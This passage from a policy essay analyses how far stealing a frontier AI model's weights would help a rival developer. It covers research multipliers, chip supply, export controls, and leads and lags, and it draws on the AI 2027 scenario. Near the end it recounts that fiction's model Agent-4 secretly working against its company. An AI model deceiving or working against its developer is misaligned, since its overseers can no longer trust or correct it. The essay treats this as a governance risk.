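A multiplier of around two or two and a half therefore seems reasonable for a leading developer in autumn 2026, though it may not hold for long. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. One year of data,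 in which the measured acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, is weak support for that extrapolation.

### What a thief would get today

For a close follower, a lag of a few months may matter more in research than on general tests. The share of work that Claude led rose from about 1% in February to 26% in August. If it grew by the same factor every month, it was about 5% in May, and if it grew by the same number of percentage points, about 14%. A developer whose models are three months behind the leader's at research might therefore have models that can lead only a fifth to a half as much of the work.

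Suppose the stolen model gives this follower a research multiplier of 2.4 and its own models give it 1.6. Research that would take humans alone twelve months would take the follower five months with the stolen model and seven and a half without it, a saving of two and a half months. If the follower could get a multiplier of only two from the stolen model because it lacks the victim's tools, the saving would fall to one and a half months. That is a substantial gain, but much less than the fivefold speed-up in Banerjee's example would give.

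A distant follower would gain less from today's models than Aschenbrenner's argument suggests. By Anthropic's measure, people still led about three quarters of the work in August and supervised the rest. Someone also has to recognise flawed experiments like GPT-6 Astra's. A country without good researchers could not get them by stealing a model's weights.

The share of code that AI writes will be a poor guide to when this changes, since it can approach 100% while people still make all the important decisions. The share of research work that AI leads is a better guide, especially if that work includes deciding what to study. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote in August. If AI led 80% of all research work with few interventions, the people leading the other 20% could in principle get through five times as much research, given enough compute.

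Even that number would come from the developer, whose researchers can help when the model gets stuck. METR's expenditure horizon is closer to the thief's position because the agents work alone. If extra money spent on agents keeps producing at least as much as the same money spent on people, the two curves no longer cross, so there is no horizon. METR notes that if this held across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated research by many definitions. It would also be the clearest measured sign that stealing a model gives the thief most of the victim's research ability. A more direct test would be to give the model to a small outside team, without the developer's tools or advice, and see whether they could keep up with a large team.

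## How far does a shortage of chips hold the thief back?

A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, even if the model could replace a whole research team. Analysts usually compare chip supplies in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. They convert other AI chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power.

### Three demands on the same chips

The thief needs compute to run copies of the stolen model, run the experiments those copies design, and train a successor.

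Running copies takes the fewest chips to start. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief needs at least 25 of them to hold a two-terabyte model. Those chips can then run many copies at once, because they can process many streams of text together.

OpenAI probably spent most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments rather than on the final training runs of its models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and other developers show the same pattern.

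A shortage of chips hinders the thief most in training a successor, since a run on half as many chips takes about twice as long. If the leader trains a model in three months on 300,000 chips, a thief with 150,000 would need six months using all of them, and 18 months if it could spare only a third. A thief with few chips can't train a large successor quickly unless it finds better methods.

A developer also needs chips to serve its customers. Epoch AI estimates that this took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A thief with no customers can put all of its chips into research.

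### An illustration with 150,000 chips

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has 1,000,000 chips and a thief has 150,000. Each uses a quarter of its chips to run copies of the same model, and every eight chips can run ten copies. The leader's 250,000 chips then run about 312,000 copies, and the thief's 37,500 run about 47,000.

A million chips is a realistic number for a leading AI developer. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic, each with a wide uncertainty range.

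The thief has 15% of the leader's copies and, if both divide the rest of their chips in the same way, 15% of its experiments. But its research need not be only 15% as fast. The leader's extra copies partly duplicate each other's work, and its extra experiments test less promising ideas. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that progress grows with the square root of research input:

thief's pace / leader's pace = √(thief's input / leader's input)

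| Thief's input, compared with the leader's | Pace if it falls in proportion | Pace under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |

At 39% of the leader's pace, the thief takes 31 months to make the progress the leader makes in 12. If the leader also uses half its chips to serve customers and the thief serves none, the thief has 30% of the leader's research input and moves at 55% of the leader's pace.

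The thief has to keep buying chips to hold its position. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the leader's computing power grew that fast and the thief's didn't grow at all, the thief's would fall from 15% of the leader's to under 4% in a year, and its relative pace would fall from 39% to 19%.

### Is research limited by experiments or by researchers?

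The square root is only a convenient assumption. How much a chip shortage slows research depends on whether the copies can make up for a lack of experiments with more reasoning, and researchers disagree about this.

Suppose the thief in the illustration uses 50,000 chips for experiments, and testing one idea takes 100 chips for a day. The thief can then run 500 tests a day, and with 47,000 copies running, 94 copies can work on each one for a day. More copies speed up progress if they can use that time to predict results, find errors in advance or design a much smaller test. But if the only way to tell which ideas work is to try them, most of the copies will be idle until chips are free.

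In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that AI could keep accelerating its own software progress beyond about a tenfold improvement in methods. One argument for such doubt is that automation multiplies the number of researchers without adding chips, so the compute available for experiments soon limits progress. Researchers also can't do all of their testing on small models that need few chips.

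Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of chips would slow progress, but they argue that better methods also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They cite image recognition, where the computing needed to run a leading system at a constant standard fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. This shows that the number of experiments can grow without more chips, but not that the computing needed per experiment falls fast enough, because researchers may need larger tests as the models grow.

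The thief's pace depends heavily on how much progress relies on the number of copies doing research and how much on experiments. Forethought's model, in which 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, implies an exponent of about 0.3 for researchers alone. If only the number of copies mattered, a thief with 15% of the leader's chips would move at 57% of the leader's pace. If only experiments mattered and all were equally useful, it would move at 15%. If both mattered equally, with an exponent of 0.3 each, it would move at about 32%. The square-root rule is a reasonable middle case, though it may slightly overstate the thief's pace.

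Newer evidence is mixed. When METR let agents work alone on a training contest, experiments made up most of the cost, and OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter limit on its research. But METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic's compute was growing at the time, though, so this is weak evidence about a thief with a fixed supply of chips.

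Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023 with far fewer chips, which means they have improved at roughly the same pace. However, they could read published research and, allegedly, distil American models, so they didn't have to discover everything themselves. A chip shortage would probably do more to slow a thief that has to find new methods through its own experiments.

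### American and Chinese shares of AI compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. A Federal Reserve estimate from October 2025, cited by Just Security, gave the United States 74% of high-end capacity and China 14%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which explains part of the difference.

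Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. This implies a national total of around two million, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using at the time.

Trade records support the claim that chip smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. By comparison, OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The estimate is near the top of Epoch AI's range, although it probably includes some chips that arrived in 2026. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026)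 reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress in December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

China can't soon replace these imports with its own chips. Huawei, its leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which together make a gap of about 99 to one. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

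The thief in the illustration would need a large part of China's best hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, roughly half of what the thief has. The largest American data centre has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's.

### What the export controls cover in late 2026

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and still bans sales of the most advanced ones. In December 2025 it loosened the rules for an older Nvidia chip, the H200. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that approved Chinese customers could buy it if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, began to review licence applications for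 such chips case by case.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had made only about 250,000 for China by early March, when it stopped to wait for Beijing to approve the imports. Huang then announced that production would restart. By November, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre compute in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

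Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this kind of rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,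 Thailand and Brazil, though many American companies there are exempt.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million on the export rules' scale for processing performance, or around 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. A Chinese customer could still rent enough chips in a data centre below the threshold to run about 950 copies of a stolen model, at the illustration's ratio of eight chips to ten copies. That many chips would be plenty for a hacking operation, but far too few to train a frontier successor.

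It is too early to know how well the rule works. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The same rule removed an export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. The removal makes little difference to theft, because someone stealing weights would not seek a licence to export them.

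### Moving the model to different chips

Chips differ in their instructions, memory and connections, so a thief may have to adapt the software before a stolen model runs well. Even a thief with plenty of Nvidia chips may have to do this, because some developers rely on other chips. Anthropic, for example, gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips.

The weights are numbers and would be the same on any chip, but a thief using a different kind of chip has to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out the multiplications. The thief also has to divide the model among chips with a different amount of memory and arrange how they exchange results. If the new chips don't support the weights' number format, the thief has to convert the weights and check that the model still works as well. Slow kernels make the shortage worse because the same work then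 takes more chips.

A close follower has a head start because it already has software for running large models on its own chips. The stolen model can also help adapt this software, and the results are easy to test if the thief has a slow but reliable version to compare them with. But OpenAI's agents failed at most complex tasks of this kind, so the thief would probably still need good engineers.

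Training on unfamiliar chips is harder than running a finished model on them. The thief has to coordinate thousands of chips for weeks, and a small numerical error can spoil a run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, full of bugs and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but argues that they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost.

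Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to support training. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the Chinese technology company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, on 50,000 domestic chips. Efficiency is a bigger problem. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimates that Huawei's system does about half as much work for the same money as the systems American companies use.

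Switching chips would probably delay a Chinese thief by weeks or months and then make all of its work more expensive. The delay matters most to a thief that only wants to use the copy for a brief advantage, while the permanent cost is the larger problem for one that plans to build successors.

### North Korea and other thieves with few chips

North Korea can't legally buy American AI chips because it is on the list of embargoed countries described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). If it had 1,000 smuggled H100s and stole a frontier model, it could run about 1,250 copies by using all the chips, and the copies could look for software flaws or write fraudulent messages around the clock. That might be enough copies for cybercrime.

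Building the next model would be much harder. The training run that took the leader three months on 300,000 chips would take 75 years on 1,000. Under the square-root rule, research on better methods would go at about 3% of the leader's pace. North Korea could fine-tune the stolen model, but it would soon fall far behind anyone training new ones.

A thief like this could rent chips through front companies, but it would have to put the stolen file on someone else's machines, where the machines' owner or an intelligence service might find it. It could also sell the weights, or trade them to a state with more chips. A theft by a country that can't use a model for research could therefore still help one that can, so developers have good reason not to judge a theft only by the thief's own hardware.

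### China

China has enough chips for a stolen research model to be very useful. If the government gave one project a third of the roughly two million H100-equivalents in the country at the end of 2025, the project would have about 38% as much compute as OpenAI had then. If it used the same model and divided its chips the same way, it would do research at about 62% of OpenAI's pace if progress scales with the square root of compute, or 38% if progress scales in proportion to compute.

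Collecting that much compute would be difficult because the chips belong to many companies, are in use by customers, and are of different kinds in different places. This is less of a problem for running copies of the model, since each group of chips can hold its own copy of the weights, or for small experiments, which can also run separately. But a large training run needs many well-connected chips working together. China could therefore put a huge automated research staff to work fairly soon after a theft but still have to wait much longer for a successor trained from scratch.

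The project's position would also get worse if China couldn't keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and most of it goes to the United States. If the leader's compute grew 2.5-fold in the year after the theft and the Chinese project's stayed the same, the project would fall from 38% of the leader's compute to 15%, the same share as the thief has in the illustration.

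## Would one theft erase a lead?

A Chinese project with a stolen research model would probably progress more slowly than its victim, because it would have fewer chips. The theft would bring it close behind at first, but the victim would then pull away. The size of the remaining lead depends on how far apart they are when the project starts using the copy and on how fast each progresses afterwards.

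### Level and pace

A developer's level is how good its best model is, and its pace is how fast that level rises. We can measure both using months of ordinary progress. One month of ordinary progress is what a leading developer achieved in a month before AI sped up its research, so a developer at pace three makes three months of ordinary progress every month.

Stealing a model gives the thief a one-time gain in capability. It also speeds up the thief's later progress, but only if the thief can use the model for research, in which case the extra progress accumulates every month.

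Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader and both have been moving at pace one. The leader then finishes a model that does much of its research, and speeds up to pace three. That is about the top of the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic in October 2026. The follower steals the model on the same day and needs a month to integrate it. The gap is the difference in level, in months of ordinary progress, and the lag is how many calendar months ago the leader was where the follower is now:

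| What the follower does | Gap after 6 months | Lag after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals nothing and stays at pace 1 | 18 | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| Steals the model but only uses it | 18 | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| Steals the model and reaches pace 1.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 19.5 | 6.5 |
| Steals the model and reaches pace 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

After six months the leader has made 18 months of progress. A follower that stole nothing has made six, which brings it to the level the leader had on the day of the theft. A follower that only uses the stolen model had a better model for five months, but its own work has now caught up with the copy, so its models are no better than if it had stolen nothing.

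At a pace of 1.5, the follower makes 7.5 months of progress in the five months after integration, which leaves a gap of 10.5 months of progress. At a pace of 3, it makes 15 months of progress, which leaves a gap of 3. Dividing the gap by the leader's pace gives the lag.

Starting from the stolen model instead of its own brings the follower five months of progress closer to the leader. That benefit never grows, but the benefit of the higher pace increases over time. At pace 1.5, it is 2.5 months of progress after half a year and 5.5 months after a year. At pace three, it is 10 months of progress after half a year and 22 months after a year.

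While both paces stay constant, the lag t months after the theft is:

lag = t − (follower's pace / leader's pace) × (t − d)

The integration delay is d, and the formula applies once the follower is improving on the stolen model. If both move at the same pace, the follower stays behind by exactly the integration delay. If the follower moves at half the leader's pace, then 11 months after the theft it is six months behind again. Under the square-root rule, a thief with the same model and a quarter of the leader's chips would move at that pace. The follower has to be faster than the leader to overtake it, and at pace four it would draw level after four months.

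### When progress speeds itself up

Constant paces are a simplification. If better models speed up research, a developer's pace depends on how capable its models are, and the leader speeds up before the follower does. Two developers with the same resources then go through the same stages at the same speeds, one after the other. The follower stays the same number of months behind, but the gap in capability grows because each of those months contains more progress.

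If software doubles at regular intervals, the leader's advantage is:

leader's software / follower's software = 2^(lag / doubling time)

With a two-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the leader's software is 1.4 times as good. With the same lag, it is four times as good if the doubling time falls to one month and about 16 times as good if the doubling time falls to two weeks.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated how much AI would speed up research on methods at four milestones. Their research multipliers show how much human research a month of lag could represent:

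| Milestone | Research multiplier | Human research that fits into one month |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply | 5 | 5 months |
| AI does all AI research as well as the best human researcher, but faster and cheaply | 25 | 2 years |
| AI is vastly better at AI research than the best human | 250 | 21 years |
| AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | 167 years |

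In their median forecast, AI reaches the second milestone in July 2027 and the third in November. A follower four months behind would therefore get its first superhuman AI researcher when the leader already had a vastly better one. They thought human researchers would need about 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third without AI.

These numbers are very uncertain. The 80% range for those 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. If the leader reaches the limits of what better methods can achieve, its progress will slow, and the follower will later reach the same limits. The gap would then be large for only a short time, and its importance would depend on what the leader could do with its advantage during that time.

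### Hoarded ideas and shared ones

A lead in ability is easy to confuse with a lead in time. An early argument about whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others confused the two, and its author later withdrew a key step.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considered a future of gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough to take over the world, whether or not the leader tries to. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could get one at 30% or more. In the industrial era, a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough, so at the faster speed a lead of four months to three years should be too.

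A project could build up such a lead by hoarding its ideas. It can use its secret ideas along with everything published, so it makes slightly faster progress than its rivals and finds more ideas to hoard. Spies and leaks can reduce this advantage, but Kokotajlo expected them to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people, companies and governments that work at about the same speed as today. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to make its first atomic bomb.

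A stolen research model weakens this part of the argument. A spy who passes on one idea has to come back for the next, but a stolen model can keep producing ideas for the thief. A single successful theft could then matter more than how often spies succeed.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew one step of his original argument, the claim that the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years. He had measured the lead in hoarded ideas and then treated it as a lead in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay a year ahead.

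The review compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Public research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

Suppose a leader has 12 ideas that a follower lacks, and each finds one idea a month, so the leader is 12 months ahead. Public research then starts to give both nine more ideas a month. The leader still has 12 extra ideas, but the follower now gains ten a month and can reach the leader's current total in 1.2 months.

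When a leader speeds up by using a model nobody else has, its rivals do not speed up with it, but a theft can let them. Suppose the follower in the first example can use the stolen model as a researcher but has to start from its own methods. At pace three, it is eight months of progress behind after six months, compared with six at the start. The difference in ability has grown, but the theft has cut the follower's lag from six months to 2.7, because eight months of progress takes only 2.7 months at that pace.

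It is unsettled which of these matters more for power. When a reader asked whether a decisive advantage would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", but still believed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs. If so, a lag of a month or two could be decisive at a multiplier of 250 but would mean little at today's speed.

### The aftermath of the theft in *AI 2027*

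*AI 2027* follows the aftermath of a theft month by month. The leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and the follower is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company that receives most of China's AI chips and the country's best researchers. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's research on methods. China steals Agent-2's weights in February.

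The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the model in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. OpenBrain notices almost at once, because an older model that monitors its network traffic raises an alarm. The US government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. It also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

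The stolen model soon falls behind. In March, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to develop Agent-3, which codes better than any human. OpenBrain's research multiplier reaches 10 by June and 25 by August, when DeepCent's is 10. DeepCent is then two months behind and moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. The gap is "more likely to lengthen than shorten".

These figures are roughly consistent. OpenBrain had a multiplier of ten in June, two months before DeepCent did. Methods account for only half of progress in the scenario, so DeepCent's multiplier of ten makes its overall progress 5.5 times as fast, while OpenBrain's multiplier of 25 makes its overall progress 13 times as fast. DeepCent therefore moves at about 42% of OpenBrain's pace.

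DeepCent took six months from the theft, including the time to get the model running, to reach a stage that OpenBrain reached in four months. Over that stretch, DeepCent was about two thirds as fast, close to the 71% that the square-root rule predicts for a developer with half the leader's compute. DeepCent was even slower relative to OpenBrain in August because OpenBrain had a better model by then.

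The two-month lag amounts to a large gap in research. At multipliers between ten and 25, OpenBrain did the equivalent of 20 to 50 months of human research in that time. At a multiplier of ten, DeepCent would need two to five months to match that, and OpenBrain would meanwhile move further ahead.

### What the scenario assumes

The scenario gives DeepCent almost all of China's AI compute, which is 10% of the world's, while OpenBrain has 20%. A real project might have a smaller share of China's chips. But if the government could pool all of them, the project might start with more chips than one American company. Its position would then depend on how fast each side added more.

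DeepCent also benefits from stolen methods, not just stolen weights. Chinese spies have been passing on OpenBrain's methods for years, and the last of them continues until August. Before the Americans catch this spy, China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. Without that help, DeepCent would probably be further behind. The scenario doesn't include a version without the theft, so we can't tell how much the stolen model helped cut DeepCent's lag from six months to two.

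"AI 2027" presents its story as one of many possible futures. Its forecasts are much less certain after 2026, when AI starts to speed up its own development, and it estimates that progress in 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than in the story.

They have also revised their forecasts several times:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this to 75%. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.
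- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts only slightly.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

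The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4%. Dates that can move so much after one report are hard to rely on.

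These revisions are about when AI will be able to do the research, so they don't test the scenario's account of what happens after a theft. But they suggest that leading developers are already near the stage at which China steals Agent-2. METR's estimate implies a research multiplier of about 2.4, which is between the scenario's multipliers of 2 for OpenBrain's latest Agent-1 and 3 for Agent-2.

Lifland and colleagues also warn that if developers train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. A follower with both would not have to rediscover the leader's methods.

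### Would any lead vanish?

Aschenbrenner claims that any American lead would vanish, whereas in the scenario a third of the earlier lag remains and is starting to grow again. The two accounts agree about the first weeks. In both, when the copy starts work, the thief is behind only by the progress the leader made while the thief was integrating the copy, however far behind it was before.

After that, the lead disappears completely only if the thief moves faster than the victim. The thief would normally have fewer chips, but it may have no customers and so could use them all for research. If the victim uses half its chips to serve customers, a thief with 60% as many chips would have 20% more compute for research. Under the square-root rule, the thief would move about 10% faster and catch up in roughly a year if the victim changed nothing.

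The leader would probably respond, though. It could move chips from customers to research, and its government could help. In *AI 2027* the White House draws up a plan to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent would then have a fifth as much compute as OpenBrain instead of half. Under the square-root rule, DeepCent's pace with an equally good model would fall from 71% of OpenBrain's to 45%.

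Other responses could slow the leader down. If it restricts access to its systems or stops work to look for intruders, the thief gains more time. In the first example, a leader that stopped all research for a month would lose its whole lead over a follower at pace three.

One theft would almost erase the lead at first, but the lead would probably return if the thief had far fewer chips. The claim that one theft erases a lead is closest to true if the thief has enough chips to match the victim's research, or if the decisive events happen before the victim can rebuild its lead. If AI progress becomes as fast as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, those events could come within months of the theft.

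### Can a lead become durable?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a lead might last because AI helps to build better AI. He wrote that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while, and "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this only a possibility and said it was unclear whether the situation would last.

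Amodei expected both sides to have powerful models if China could get the chips. He did not expect that balance to last, since China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and has a large industrial base. On this view, a theft that let China catch up in AI could put it ahead in military power.

A theft could also leave China between those two situations, with the model but not the chips. China could then use the best model in the world, but it would run fewer copies and fewer experiments than the leader. The leader would keep its advantage in chips but lose the advantage of having a better AI researcher until it built its next model.

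Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the argument about a durable lead in more detail. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and this cycle speeds up as models do more of the research. The company thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against chip smuggling, the use of data centres abroad and distillation. It cites a study that found stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

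Even with that advantage, a theft could interrupt the lead for a long time. Suppose a Chinese developer 12 months behind steals the leader's model, takes a month to integrate it and has one eleventh of the compute. Under the square-root rule, it does research at 30% of the leader's pace. Its lag falls to one month and takes almost 17 months to return to 12. The lead may be durable in the sense that it eventually returns, but it won't help if the most dangerous or powerful models arrive before then.

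In that paper, Anthropic recommends policies on chips, distillation and the export of American AI. None of them is about protecting weights, although a lead of 12 to 24 months would make a theft much more valuable to China than it is today.

More compute also may not have produced a growing lead so far, since Chinese developers have kept pace with far fewer chips. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, their access to American chips through loopholes, and distillation. That is plausible, but Anthropic competes with these companies, and nobody can test the explanation until the loopholes have been closed for a while.

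### What a year buys that a month does not

A leader can use part of its lead to make its models safer. How long it can stop before the follower catches up depends on the follower's pace:

time the leader can stop = gap / follower's pace

Six months after the theft in the first example, the leader could stop for 18 months if the follower had only used the stolen model. The leader could stop for seven months if the theft had raised the follower's pace to 1.5, and for one month if the pace had risen to three. From the first case to the last, the follower's lag falls from six months to one, but the time available for safety work falls from 18 months to one because the theft also makes the follower faster.

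This formula overstates the time if the follower speeds up as its models improve. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's progress accelerated over the two months before August. DeepCent, working at two thirds of OpenBrain's speed at each stage, would need about three months to make the same progress. OpenBrain could therefore stop for slightly longer than the lag, but not for a year.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models behave as intended) could greatly reduce the danger from later models. Slowing down made little sense in 2023, he argues, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about those risks, but researchers can now do so with current models. A leader that is only a month ahead can't take an extra year unless its rivals slow down too.

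Smaller precautions also use up part of a lead. One proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If only the leader followed the rule, it would lose about a sixth of a 12-month lead, but if it were only one month ahead, it would fall about a month behind. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would cause a delay of about two weeks if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress.

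Some precautions shorten a lead by less than they appear to. Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But Lifland estimates that the pause delays dangerous abilities by only two to three days, partly because other research continues, though the true figure may be slightly higher. A developer with a one-month lead could accept that delay and stay ahead.

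A short lead also makes it harder to act on uncertain evidence. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its new model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to go back to Agent-3. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives considers the case in October, and the chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

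This is fiction, but the same concern appears in research on how a real project should work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that when tests are inconclusive, a project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary will overtake it. The proposed protections include checkpoints at which a board must approve further development, as well as a plan prepared in advance for responding to the theft of weights. Without such a plan, leaders would have to decide how much risk to accept just after learning that their lead had shrunk.

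Amodei described the same pressure to ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States and China were nearly tied in AI, both would have strong economic and military reasons to continue developing it, and almost nothing would stop them unless there were very strong evidence of danger.

There is less agreement about whether even a year would be enough. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. On this view, the leader wouldn't have enough time to solve the problem even without a theft. A theft that cut the lead from a year to a month would do the most harm if the necessary work took several months. It would matter little if the work took only a week, because a month would still be enough.

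A lead over China is also difficult to use when American companies are racing each other. If they are only a few months apart, a company that stops for six months loses its place to another American company long before a Chinese developer catches up from a year behind. The companies can use the country's lead for safety work only if they slow down together, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. If they do coordinate, the lead over China limits how long they can wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

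A smaller lead could also change the chances of an agreement, but it is unclear in which direction. Anthropic expects talks with China on safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. In *AI 2027*, China is behind and wants a treaty, but American diplomats don't respond to its overtures. A successful theft might make the United States more willing to negotiate and China less so.

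## When is theft worth most, and when must protection be ready?

Each new model can do more AI research than the last, so a thief has a reason to wait for a better one. But developers are improving their security, and a thief who waits too long may be unable to steal the better model.

### Steal now or wait

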